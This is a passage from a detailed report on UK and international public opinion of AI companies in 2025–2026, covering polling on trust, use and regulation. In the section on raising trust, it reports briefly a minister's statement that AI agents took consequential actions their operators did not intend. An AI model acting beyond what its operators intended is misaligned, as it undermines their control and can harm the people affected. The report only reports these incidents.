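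People who use AI see a clearer benefit to themselves than they do accuracy. Between March and July 2026, YouGov asked UK AI users which tools gave accurate or inaccurate information, and which had a positive or negative impact on how they worked, thought or felt:

| Net score among AI users | Accuracy | Personal impact |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.3 | 19.0 |
| Gemini | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Copilot | 3.6 | 10.1 |
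| Alexa | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Claude | 1.9 | 2.9 |

A person can find ChatGPT useful for drafting an email without relying on it for facts. Claude's scores are low partly because few people know it. Among users who had heard of it, its accuracy score was 5.2.

These ratings leave out people who dislike AI enough to avoid it, which makes every brand look better. ChatGPT's accuracy score was positive among AI users but negative among everyone who had heard of it, so non-users must rate it considerably worse.

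Users also seem willing to change brands. The share who preferred ChatGPT fell from 35.8% in March to 30.7% in July, while Gemini's share rose from 7.0% to 11.4%. But YouGov's minimum sample for March was just over 100, and a sample that small would give ChatGPT's share a margin of error of about nine points. If the shift is real, it suggests people who tire of one AI product often move to another instead of giving up AI.

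Liking a product probably explains much of its use, but not why someone would use AI every day while wishing it didn't exist.

### Is AI hard to avoid?

The polling firm Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults from 12 to 15 June 2026. One respondent wrote of AI, "Although I use it every day I really wish it wasn't a thing". The respondent also doubted that anyone could get by without AI now. Roar News, a King's College London student newspaper, published the comment in *The Imminent Burst* (2026).

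*AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) found that a majority of people surveyed thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. King's College London gives the figure as 70%. It also reports that the share of adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52%, while the share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. With samples of about 2,000, a four-point change is only just larger than chance would usually produce, but the ONS found a bigger change in the same direction.

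People can't easily stop Google from putting an AI summary above the search results or a bank from answering queries with a chatbot, but they can choose whether to open ChatGPT at home. The 70% figure therefore explains how people come across AI better than why they choose to use it.

Work and education fall in between, because an employer may expect staff to use AI, and a student may fear falling behind classmates who do. In June, 41% of adults told the ONS they had used AI for work or education in the past year, more than had used it at home (27%) or for hobbies (23%). In the YouGov brand ratings, 15.9% of knowledge workers and 8.6% of frontline workers preferred Copilot, which Microsoft builds into its office software. We would expect this if some people use whatever their employer supplies.

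But much use looks voluntary. Verian found that 55% of adults used AI to find information or research a topic, 29% to write letters, emails or other short messages, and 21% to make pictures or videos. Few employers require people to make pictures or videos with AI.

People can also cut back, and 42% of Deltapoll's respondents said they deliberately limited their use. The most common reasons were concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%) and a preference for continuing to work as they do now (22%). The second reason has little to do with disliking AI companies. Devlin and colleagues add that a lack of skills does not fully explain why people reject AI.

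Reluctant users may usually limit their use of AI rather than boycott it or accept it fully. In April, 48% told King's College London that they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, but only 26% disagreed that they would use AI in future. So at least 22% of the public would rather avoid AI but have not ruled out using it. Someone who gives up ChatGPT loses its help immediately, but losing one user would hardly affect OpenAI, so even a determined critic may see little point in stopping.

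### Good for me, bad for society?

People may also use AI because they expect to gain from it, even if they think it will do more harm than good overall. In the ONS survey, 36% of adults expected AI to benefit them, but only 13% thought it had more benefits than risks. So at least 23% expected to benefit without thinking that the benefits outweighed the risks, though many of them may have thought the two were equal.

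A more direct comparison gives less support to the idea that people see AI as a private benefit and a public harm. In April, 27% of respondents told King's College London that AI would improve their life, while 28% said it was positive for the UK and 24% said it was positive for humanity. If that idea were right, the first figure should be much higher than the other two.

The gap between how people think AI affects them and how they think it affects society is wider for harms such as job losses and damage to people's thinking. In King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, nearly six in ten agreed with a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Someone halfway through a career could believe that and still use Claude at work every day. A new graduate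 would find it harder to treat the harm as somebody else's problem, which may be one reason so many young adults would get rid of generative AI.

Britons similarly see social media as better for themselves than for others. In YouGov's June survey, social media users were as likely to say it did them good as harm, but 43% of adults thought its effect on the average person was negative and only 21% thought it was positive. Among people who spent more than four hours a day on it, 35% said its effect on them was positive and 24% said it was negative, yet 76% thought it was bad for under-16s and 66% supported banning under-16s from having accounts.

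### What social media users think of social media companies

The June survey also shows how opinion of an unpopular industry varies with use of its products:

| Time on social media per day | Respondents | Unfavourable to the companies (%) | Want to spend less time on it (%) | Positive effect on me (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 minutes | 436 | 67 | 31 | 17 |
| 30–60 minutes | 486 | 60 | 50 | 28 |
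| 1–2 hours | 388 | 52 | 58 | 26 |
| 2–3 hours | 242 | 41 | 66 | 29 |
| 3–4 hours | 118 | 46 | 67 | 44 |
| More than 4 hours | 140 | 36 | 67 | 35 |

The heaviest users were 31 points less hostile than the lightest, with a margin of error of about nine points. The small rise at three to four hours could easily be due to chance. Most of the remaining respondents did not use social media, and about three quarters of them must have had an unfavourable view for the national figure to reach 57%.

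The heaviest social media users were the least critical of the companies but among the most dissatisfied with their own habits. Two thirds of them wanted to spend less time on social media, compared with 31% of the lightest users. Perhaps heavy users blame themselves for the time they spend, while people who have already cut down blame the companies.

Age and sex explain only part of the difference in hostility between the heaviest and lightest users. People under 25 made up about a third of the heaviest users, and they were less hostile than older adults. Giving each user the average rating for their age group would produce a gap of about five points, and using the average for their sex would produce a gap of about four. The difference between heavy and light users also varied by industry. The heaviest users were nine points less hostile than the lightest to utility companies, but only two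 points less hostile to tobacco companies.

None of this shows whether use affects opinion or opinion affects use. Using social media may make people like the companies more, for instance because they enjoy it or want to justify the time they spend. Just as plausibly, people who dislike the companies cut down or leave, so the remaining heavy users are those who disliked the companies least. Some other trait, such as how much a person worries about privacy, could also affect both use and opinion.

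Recent trends are some evidence that using AI doesn't make people like it much more. Enock and Margetts cite surveys in which the share of the public who had ever used a chatbot of this kind rose from 40% in 2025 to 58% in 2026, but opinion of AI got worse over that period. Use could still have had a small positive effect that bad news outweighed.

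## Is Britain unusual?

Britain is one of the more sceptical countries about AI and the companies that make it. Americans, Canadians and Australians hold similar views, as do people in parts of Europe. People in much of Asia, Africa and South America are far more positive.

Most international surveys measure opinions of AI rather than of the companies that make it. The one clear exception is GlobeScan's survey of nearly 32,000 people in 33 countries and territories, which covered AI companies as an industry.

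### How AI companies rank in 33 places

GlobeScan ran the survey online in July and August 2025, according to Trellis' *AI companies face uneven public perceptions*. It asked people to rate 21 types of company on "how well they fulfill their responsibilities to society compared to other types of companies". An industry's net score is the share who rated it "above average" or "among the very best", minus the share who rated it "below average" or "among the very worst". Worldwide, the scores in GlobeScan's *Industries Ranked by Social License to Operate* run from +31 for farming to −5 for mining.

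GlobeScan's *Technology, Computers, and AI* (2026) ranked technology and computer companies second among industries worldwide, at +26, and AI companies eighth. In the UK, technology companies were in the top five, but AI companies ranked much lower. GlobeScan found the same split in the United States, Canada and Australia, and AI was among the lower-rated industries in North America and much of Europe. AI companies ranked high in China and Kenya, and the Chinese placed them close to technology companies.

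People in some countries give more positive answers to almost any survey question, which makes percentages hard to compare between countries. GlobeScan's ranking largely avoids this problem because it compares AI companies with other industries rated by the same people. If Kenyans rated AI companies highly only because they tend to answer positively, they would rate airlines and banks highly too.

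Ranking industries can make small differences between them look large. The worldwide scores of all 21 industries fall within 36 points, so neighbours in the ranking are less than two points apart on average. With around 970 respondents per country, chance could move a national score by four or five points, enough to shift an industry several places in the middle of the table. The gap between technology and AI companies in Britain is probably too wide to be due to chance, but the exact rank of AI companies in any one country means little.

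GlobeScan's list also had no separate entries for tobacco, gambling, utilities or social media. AI companies would presumably look better in the British ranking if it included the industries Britons dislike most. GlobeScan finished its interviews more than a year before YouGov's October 2026 poll, so it missed most of the recent decline in British opinion of AI.

### American opinion of AI companies

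Americans distrust AI companies, though they distrust several other institutions more. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, gives results from a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 US adults on 6 May, which asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly:

| | Net trust to use AI responsibly |
|---|---|
| Yourself | +16 |
| Healthcare providers and hospitals | −1 |
| Banks and financial institutions | −7 |
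| AI companies | −14 |
| Large tech companies | −18 |
| News organisations | −22 |
| Social media platforms | −23 |
| The federal government | −28 |

AI companies did slightly better here than "large tech companies", whereas GlobeScan found technology companies far ahead. The four-point difference could be due to chance, but the technology firms clearly had no advantage. The word "large" may bring Meta and Amazon to mind, while "technology and computer companies" may suggest a firm that makes laptops. In Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*, 59% of Americans viewed the computer industry positively, the second-best result of 25 sectors. Britons may also see computer firms differently from large tech companies. If so, the 51% who did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest could be a fair guide to opinion of AI companies after all.

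The Morning Consult survey also covers honesty, which British pollsters have mostly not asked about. Only 13% of Americans agreed that AI companies were upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products, and only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy. But no more than 33% agreed that the companies dismissed or downplayed legitimate concerns, so many people agreed with neither the positive statements nor the negative one.

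Many Americans have no opinion of individual AI firms either. Across nine leading AI brands, an average of 58% didn't know whether they trusted the brand "to do the right thing". The figure for Anthropic was 73%. Those with an opinion were more positive than negative. Average net trust in these nine brands and Apple Intelligence rose from about 6 in January 2025 to 12 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026.

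Other pollsters have asked Americans about businesses that use AI, a much broader group than AI companies. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 76% thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, up from 73% a year earlier. Both changes are small, and someone who distrusts an insurer's chatbot may have no objection to the company that built the model.

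The party split has changed more. Axios and Harris run an annual poll that ranks the reputations of 100 highly visible companies. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, Axios reported in May 2026. The gap also widened in Morning Consult's trust scores for AI brands. Democrats' net trust fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18.

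Axios suggests that President Trump's support for AI may have reassured some Republicans, but Gallup found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35%, the largest drop of any political group.

Anthropic, which had a party gap of only one point, ranked 15th, while OpenAI ranked 68th. A single rating for "AI companies" would hide that difference in both Britain and America.

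### AI among other American industries

The best American comparison of AI with tobacco and gambling is now two years old. In December 2024, YouGov asked Americans whether industries generally acted "in the best interests of Americans", and AI did far better than tobacco or gambling. But AI's net score was −12, compared with +27 for the technology industry, so these respondents separated AI from the rest of technology as sharply as GlobeScan's did.

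YouGov's results for particular groups now look dated:

| AI acts in Americans' best interests, December 2024 (%) | Agree | Disagree | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 43 | 41 | +2 |
| Republicans | 33 | 57 | −24 |
| Aged 18–29 | 58 | 32 | +26 |
| Aged 65 and over | 24 | 55 | −31 |

Democrats were then the friendlier party, and young adults were the friendliest age group. By spring 2026, Republicans trusted AI brands more than Democrats did, and Gen Z trusted them least of any generation (+4.1, compared with +17.7 for millennials). The questions differ, but Gallup asked the same question each year and found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

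The age and party divides in American opinion therefore seem to have changed in under two years, and British patterns could change as quickly. Young Britons seem relatively friendly to AI in several surveys, yet more than half of 18-to-24-year-olds would get rid of generative AI.

YouGov does not seem to have repeated the 2024 question, but it has since included AI in two other lists of industries. In YouGov's *Industry Jobs* (December 2025), 27% of Americans thought the country would be better off if more people worked in AI, and 31% thought it would be worse off. The figures for technology were 57% and 6%.

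In YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (March 2026), 59% of Americans wanted AI to be much more regulated, compared with 37% for gambling and 35% for tobacco. Tobacco already faces many rules, and 28% wanted no change to them, compared with 8% for AI, so these figures don't show that Americans like AI less than tobacco.

### American opinion of the technology

Americans have also become more negative about AI itself. In 2026, Gallup found that 39% thought it did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 and nearly back to the 2023 level of 40%.

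Other measures worsened too. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the share who told Morning Consult they did not trust AI at all rose from 27% to 36%. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults in June, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

The American figures are strikingly close to those from the Office for National Statistics in Britain:

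| % | US (Gallup, 2026) | Great Britain (ONS, June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good / more risks than benefits | 39 | 38 |
| Equal | 52 | 43 |
| More good than harm / more benefits than risks | 9 | 13 |

The two publics are similarly gloomy and became gloomier over roughly the same period, so a purely British cause, such as a domestic political row, is less likely to explain much of the decline. The comparison is inexact, though, because a person can see a serious "risk" in something that has not yet done any "harm".

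### Britain in wider surveys

In the 2026 survey by Ipsos, Britons were more nervous than average about products and services that use AI and much less excited:

| % | Great Britain | 32-country average |
|---|---|---|
| AI products and services make me nervous | 62 | 50 |
| AI products and services make me excited | 29 | 51 |
| Trust companies using AI to protect my data | 37 | 47 |
| Trust AI not to discriminate or show bias | 38 | 55 |
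| AI has profoundly changed my daily life | 35 | 54 |
| Use AI tools I don't fully trust | 50 | 63 |
| Expect AI to replace my job within five years | 22 | 35 |

Some of these gaps may arise because Britons are more reluctant to agree with survey statements in general. They were less likely than average to agree with the favourable statements, but also less likely to expect AI to take their job or to say they used tools they did not trust. That reluctance would not explain why Britons were more nervous than average, so their nervousness, at least, seems to be real.

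Ipsos groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as English-speaking countries that are anxious about AI. Morning Consult's figures on ChatGPT partly support this. Britain's net trust score of 11.2 was the fifth lowest of 28 countries, with Canada (3.0) and Australia (6.7) at the bottom and the United States at 18.0. But the Netherlands (10.0) and Sweden (10.5) also scored below Britain. Italy doesn't fit the grouping either. It was the only country to match the American level of concern in Pew's 25-country survey of 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

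Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT rose by 4.6 points in the UK but fell in the United States, Canada and Australia. Trust in ChatGPT can rise while opinion of AI in general falls, as Britons' mixed ratings of ChatGPT and the AI industry already suggest.

Trust scores depend heavily on the question asked. YouGov's trust score for ChatGPT in Britain was −36.7, almost 50 points below Morning Consult's, so comparisons between countries are only reliable within a single survey.

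### Why do countries differ?

Income may partly explain the differences between countries, but South Korea and Russia don't fit the pattern. Among the countries Morning Consult tracks, ChatGPT's net trust averaged 62 in Africa, about 50 in South America and Asia, and 20 in Europe. GlobeScan also found warmer views of AI companies in emerging markets. But in South Korea, a rich country, ChatGPT's net trust was 47.1, and only 16% of South Koreans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. In Russia, which is poorer than Britain, ChatGPT's net trust was 12.7, about the same as in Britain.

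Within countries, however, richer people are less wary of AI. Americans earning at least $100,000 gave AI companies a net trust score of +11, while those earning under $50,000 gave them −22. In Britain, too, people on low incomes are more worried about AI. Something other than personal income must therefore make people in rich countries more wary.

Age can explain only a small part of the gap. Rich countries tend to have older populations, and older Britons trust ChatGPT less. Those aged 65 and over gave it a score of −6.5, compared with 25.8 among those aged 30 to 44. But Indians aged 65 and over gave it 72.3, far higher than either group of Britons.

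In Ipsos' 2025 survey of 30 countries, reported in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, the countries most excited about AI tended to be those most confident that it would benefit their economies, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. In 2026, only 18% of Britons expected AI to improve the national economy over the next three to five years, and 14% expected it to improve the job market.

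People who like AI tend to expect good things of it, so excitement and economic hope could both reflect the same general attitude, rather than one explaining the other. A better test would compare opinion with actual growth in wages or jobs, which doesn't depend on how people feel about AI.

Trust in government could also matter, since people may worry less about powerful companies if they expect the state to restrain them. Stanford HAI reports that 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54% and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. Most Britons doubt their government's ability to manage AI, which is consistent with this explanation. Yet Americans still trusted ChatGPT somewhat more than Britons did. Distrust of government may lower opinion of AI companies, but it can't explain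 the order of the countries where opinion is lowest.

The evidence on exposure, or how much people use AI, is the most contradictory. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, over 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used AI regularly at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. Trust was also high in those five countries, which would suggest that using AI leads people to trust it more.

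However, online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are young, urban and well educated. Stanford HAI notes that this was a particular problem in Nigeria, and that data on whole populations show the opposite pattern, with higher AI use in richer countries. The researchers found that the national differences remained after they adjusted for age and education, but this can't make up for leaving out people who are not online. The other online surveys have the same problem, so the gap between Britain and countries such as Nigeria or India may be smaller than it appears.

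Changes over time don't show a consistent link between use and trust either. In Japan, the share of people using ChatGPT rose by almost 16 percentage points in the year to April 2026, and trust also rose. In the United States, use of AI chatbots grew from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, but trust in AI brands has fallen since October 2025.

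## What do Britons want done about AI companies?

Most Britons want laws that bind AI companies, and very few want to rely on the companies' own promises about safety. Support for regulation is as strong on the right as on the left, but few people rank AI among their most important issues. By early December 2026, ministers had proposed international guardrails but no AI bill.

### Binding rules or voluntary promises?

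The most detailed evidence comes from Diffusion's *UK Compass*, the full report of the December 2025 survey. YouGov collected the data for Diffusion, which partnered with the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. The report advises campaigners on how to win support for stricter rules, so Diffusion had some interest in strong results.

In the survey, 85% said the UK needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, and 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. That wording favours the first answer, because hardly anyone opposes safety and the question mentioned no drawbacks of stronger laws.

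Diffusion also gave people six pairs of statements and asked which one in each pair was closer to their own view. This works better than asking whether they agree with a single statement, because many respondents tend to agree with whatever they read.

| Stricter option | % | Looser option | % | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems | 78 | Trust leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily | 10 | 11 |
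| Creators must give permission and be paid when their work trains AI | 70 | AI companies need access to copyrighted work to keep the UK competitive | 17 | 14 |
| American AI makes the UK too dependent on foreign powers | 69 | American AI keeps the UK at the cutting edge | 15 | 16 |
| Tighter restrictions on children's use of AI tools | 67 | Young people should use AI to prepare for a digital world | 23 | 11 |
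| A national digital ID would give too much power to track people | 51 | A digital ID would simplify access to services | 35 | 14 |
| No NHS data for private companies, even anonymised | 48 | Share anonymised NHS data to develop treatments | 41 | 11 |

The looser option did best when it offered a benefit people could easily picture, such as new medical treatments. In the question on oversight, the looser option was only to trust the companies, while the stricter one gave the government power over systems already described in the question as "risky". The result would probably have been closer if people had been asked to weigh the same powers against slower access to useful tools.

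Still, wording is unlikely to explain the whole lead. When Verian asked respondents about concern instead of confidence, the negative share moved by about 30 points. If a similar change moved 30 points from the stricter oversight option to the looser one, the stricter option would still lead by 48% to 40%. People who chose the stricter option also felt more strongly about it. Overall, 44% strongly preferred government powers, and 2% strongly preferred voluntary management.

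Diffusion's 85% comes from a different question than the 62% from 2023 and the 72% from 2024/25, though Diffusion presents the three figures as a rising trend. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) reports the two earlier figures as the shares who said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. Support may well have grown between the first two surveys, but the last 13 points could come entirely from the change of question.

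The agreement between left and right is better established. Sippy and colleagues found equally high support for AI regulation on the left and the right. They suggest that digital skills and income may influence attitudes to regulation more than politics does.

YouGov (2026) got a similarly lopsided result from its daily question of 19 February, which it seems to have asked for itself rather than for a client. It asked which view of the development of AI came closest to respondents' own. One answer drew 79%, another 8% and a third, presumably "don't know", 13%. The split resembles Diffusion's result on oversight, so the 79% probably chose a cautious answer. This is only an inference from the numbers, and the result should not count as support for any particular policy.

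### Who should oversee the companies?

People who want stronger laws but distrust the government may want someone other than ministers to enforce them. Independent regulators had the highest net favourability of any institution in Diffusion's survey, at +26. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, scored −8, but 54% had no opinion of it. It is part of a government department and has no legal powers of its own.

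However, "independent regulator" is a flattering description. People may like the idea of a watchdog more than they like the regulator that oversees their water company, and they would not necessarily rate a real AI regulator as highly as the idea of one.

Many Britons also want less dependence on American companies. Diffusion found a net favourability of −24 for "AI technology companies" and −33 for "US AI technology companies". It also split the sample at random into three groups and asked how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI capabilities. In the group that saw no mention of another country, 53% said it was extremely or very important. The figure was 63% when the question added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" and 55% when it added "before China does". With roughly 900 people in each group, chance could explain the two-point difference but is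 unlikely to explain the ten-point one.

The score of −24 is close to the −22 that YouGov found in January 2025 and far better than the roughly −45 implied by the October 2026 figure. The labels differ, but the comparison fits the other evidence that much of the decline in opinion of AI firms came in 2026.

### Billionaires and Big Tech

Diffusion reports that presenting regulation as a way to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" appeals to both Green and Reform voters. Given a choice between that and encouraging business and engineers to drive growth, 63.5% of people chose the first and 27.1% the second. The first option won among people intending to vote Green (90%), Labour (62%) and Reform (55%), while Conservatives were almost evenly split, with 47% for and 49% against.

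This is weak evidence about AI because the wording in the full report does not mention AI or even technology. A Reform voter might want billionaires to pay more tax without wanting a new law on AI models. The word "unchecked" also encourages people to want a check. Diffusion's summary page nevertheless presents the result as support for reining in "the US tech billionaires behind AI", and it gives Labour's figure as 73%.

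Such agreement can shrink considerably when the question is about enforcing actual laws, as a survey by YouGov (2025) shows. YouGov polled 2,342 UK adults on 26 and 27 August 2025 for a client it lists as Tax Justice, presumably the campaign group Tax Justice UK. It asked about "Big Tech companies", not AI companies.

In YouGov's polling, 45% of Britons said UK enforcement of laws on Big Tech's influence and power was too relaxed, 18% said it was about right and 6% said it was too rigorous. Almost a third did not know. YouGov also asked whether the UK should continue to enforce its laws, "even if this damages relations with President Trump", or relax enforcement to improve those relations. 67% wanted to continue enforcement and 11% wanted to relax it.

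The second question favours enforcement because most people think a country should enforce its own laws, and some respondents will have disliked the idea of changing the rules to please Trump. The 45% is therefore a better guide to how many people already had a complaint about enforcement.

Reform voters were split on the second question, with 39% for continuing and 37% for relaxing, while 86% of Green voters wanted to continue. The two groups share a dislike of billionaires but differ on this dispute with American technology companies.

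### Should the government try to raise trust?

Gilbert and Zandermann, writing for the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argue that low trust is slowing the spread of useful AI. They cite a survey of 3,727 people on Ipsos' random-probability panel, which the institute and Ipsos ran in May and June 2025. The most common barrier to using generative AI was a lack of trust in its content (38%), followed by privacy (32%) and ethics (28%).

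The strongest version of this argument is that people lose out by avoiding AI. If an AI tool finds cancers earlier or shortens waiting lists, patients who refuse it will be worse off, and so will everyone else if public hostility stops the NHS from buying it. Gilbert and Zandermann compare AI with genetically modified crops, which could reduce hunger but still have a small market in many countries because of public hostility.

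People who use AI are less afraid of it. Among workers, 56% of those who had not used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week. After allowing for age, income, education and other traits, weekly users were 20% more likely to see AI as an opportunity for society.

The institute wants the government to apply AI to problems people care about, test it in real services, fill gaps in the law, fund training and hold public events such as open days and lectures. It does not propose a publicity campaign. Gilbert and Zandermann write that marketing cannot build "justified trust", which requires good intentions and systems that work.

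Campaigners for stricter laws reply that people can understand AI well and still object to it. Diffusion divided the public into six groups. In one, the "Pragmatic Sceptics", 82% had used AI and 81% were concerned about it. Diffusion concludes that anyone trying to "educate" such people out of their worries misunderstands the problem.

This reply is only partly convincing. Diffusion used concern about AI to form the groups, so unsurprisingly some are much more worried than others. Its own survey also found that 31% of people who had used AI were excited about it, compared with 11% of those who had not, which fits the institute's argument. But, as Gilbert and Zandermann accept, neither survey shows that using AI makes people more positive about it. Opinion of AI also got worse in 2026, even as use grew.

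The campaigners' best argument is that it is sensible to distrust companies that nobody can compel to keep their promises. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend, in incidents from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). If such failures happen while companies set most of their own rules, persuading the public to relax would make people's beliefs less accurate. Diffusion argues that governments should aim for trustworthiness rather than trust, a distinction it borrows from the philosopher Onora O'Neill.

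Gilbert and Zandermann respond that alarm can also produce bad laws. They give the example of Germany, whose government decided to close all its nuclear power plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident. They say this led to more use of fossil fuels and higher electricity prices. They think Britain's existing approach, in which each regulator handles AI in its own sector, is sound but needs strengthening.

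Both sides want safeguards, and neither thinks advertising will be enough. They disagree mainly about whether the law should give the state new powers over the companies that build the most advanced models. The evidence about trust and adoption can support either side on that question. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a cross-party group of MPs, started from the institute's premise that AI will not spread through the economy without trust, but recommended much of what campaigners want, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

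### Where UK law stands

The UK has no law dedicated to the safety of the most advanced AI models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, the new Labour government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as UKTN's *King’s Speech* (2024) reported. The May 2026 speech included no dedicated AI bill, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). One of its 37 bills would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes.

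Other laws do apply to AI companies. Narayan claimed at Labour's conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. He added that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The lawyer John Buyers, quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought Narayan was overstating the effect of copyright law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed work risks a civil lawsuit from the work's owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

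The copyright rule that 70% of Diffusion's respondents preferred already exists in part, but its reach is limited. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the use of its photographs, but dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence that it took place in the UK.

Some MPs want to go much further. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI published a letter supporting the bill, signed by more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties, including 15 former ministers. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government opposed the bill, and backbench bills rarely become law without government support. None of the polls above tested support for a ban, so they don't show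 how many of the 85% who want "stronger laws" would support one.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's proposals are closer to what people told Diffusion they wanted. The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The government has no statutory right of access to new models, companies have no duty to report incidents, and nobody has the power to restrict or halt a model's release. The AI Security Institute depends on companies cooperating voluntarily. A day after the committee published its report, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to open the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI and call for binding rules (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

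Andy Burnham, the prime minister, responded to the growing concern on 30 November with four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that does good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he wants other countries to agree to the principles during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to pass a cyber security bill, which covers essential services and data centres but would not let the government stop an AI company from releasing a model.

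Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, which gives an international agreement a clear advantage over a British law. But an agreement depends on other governments, whereas Parliament could act alone to require companies to report incidents in Britain.

### Have politicians or companies responded to the polls?

No minister, party or AI company seems to have replied publicly to YouGov's October figures, though ministers have responded to public anxiety in more general terms. Eleven days after YouGov published the figures, Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that people were right to expect the government to take AI's risks seriously. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He sounded more open to a new law than he had in his conference remarks, but he committed to nothing specific.

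According to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham told MPs that the public needed confidence that AI could be a force for good. He also said that people at leading AI companies, including Anthropic, were worried about the pace of development and had indicated that governments needed to intervene. If Burnham described their views fairly, some companies agree with the public that voluntary action is not enough, though they may want very different rules.

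### How much does AI matter to voters?

Few people consider AI a top concern. When Diffusion asked which issues mattered most, 29% said the cost of living, 23% immigration, 17% the NHS and 11% jobs, while AI was in the low single digits. A party could therefore take a position on AI that most of the public opposes and lose few votes.

Diffusion argues that this understates AI's importance, because people encounter it through other issues. Most people (74%) expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and participants in the paper's focus groups complained about automated job rejections and prices set by algorithms. AI could become politically important if many people lost work because of it. For now, someone angry about the price of insurance will probably vote on the cost of living, whatever a party says about regulating AI models.

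Diffusion also claims that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map". People who had stopped supporting Labour since 2024 were more worried about AI than those who still supported it, but they may also have been more worried about other issues, such as immigration and prices. It suggests that anxious voters move to Reform where trust in the government is low and to the Greens where it is higher, but its regional figures don't fit this well. Reform gained 11 points in the East Midlands, where 64% had no trust at all in the government on AI, and 21 points in Scotland, where 51% had none.

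There is better evidence that supporters of regulation are more politically active than its opponents. Diffusion found them more likely to vote. In the two most anxious of its six groups, more than half had signed a petition in the past year and about a quarter had contacted their MP. Among the "Market Optimists", the group most sympathetic to the industry, 45% had done nothing of the kind. The petitions could have been about anything, but MPs considering an AI bill would probably hear more from members of the public who support it than from those who oppose it. Companies can lobby ministers directly, so they need public support less.

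Diffusion asked these questions nine months before the warnings of September 2026, and AI may have moved up the list since then. Even if it hasn't, a popular rule can succeed without being anyone's main reason for voting. For example, most adults wanted to ban under-16s from social media, and by October Narayan was citing the government's announcement of such a ban as an achievement.
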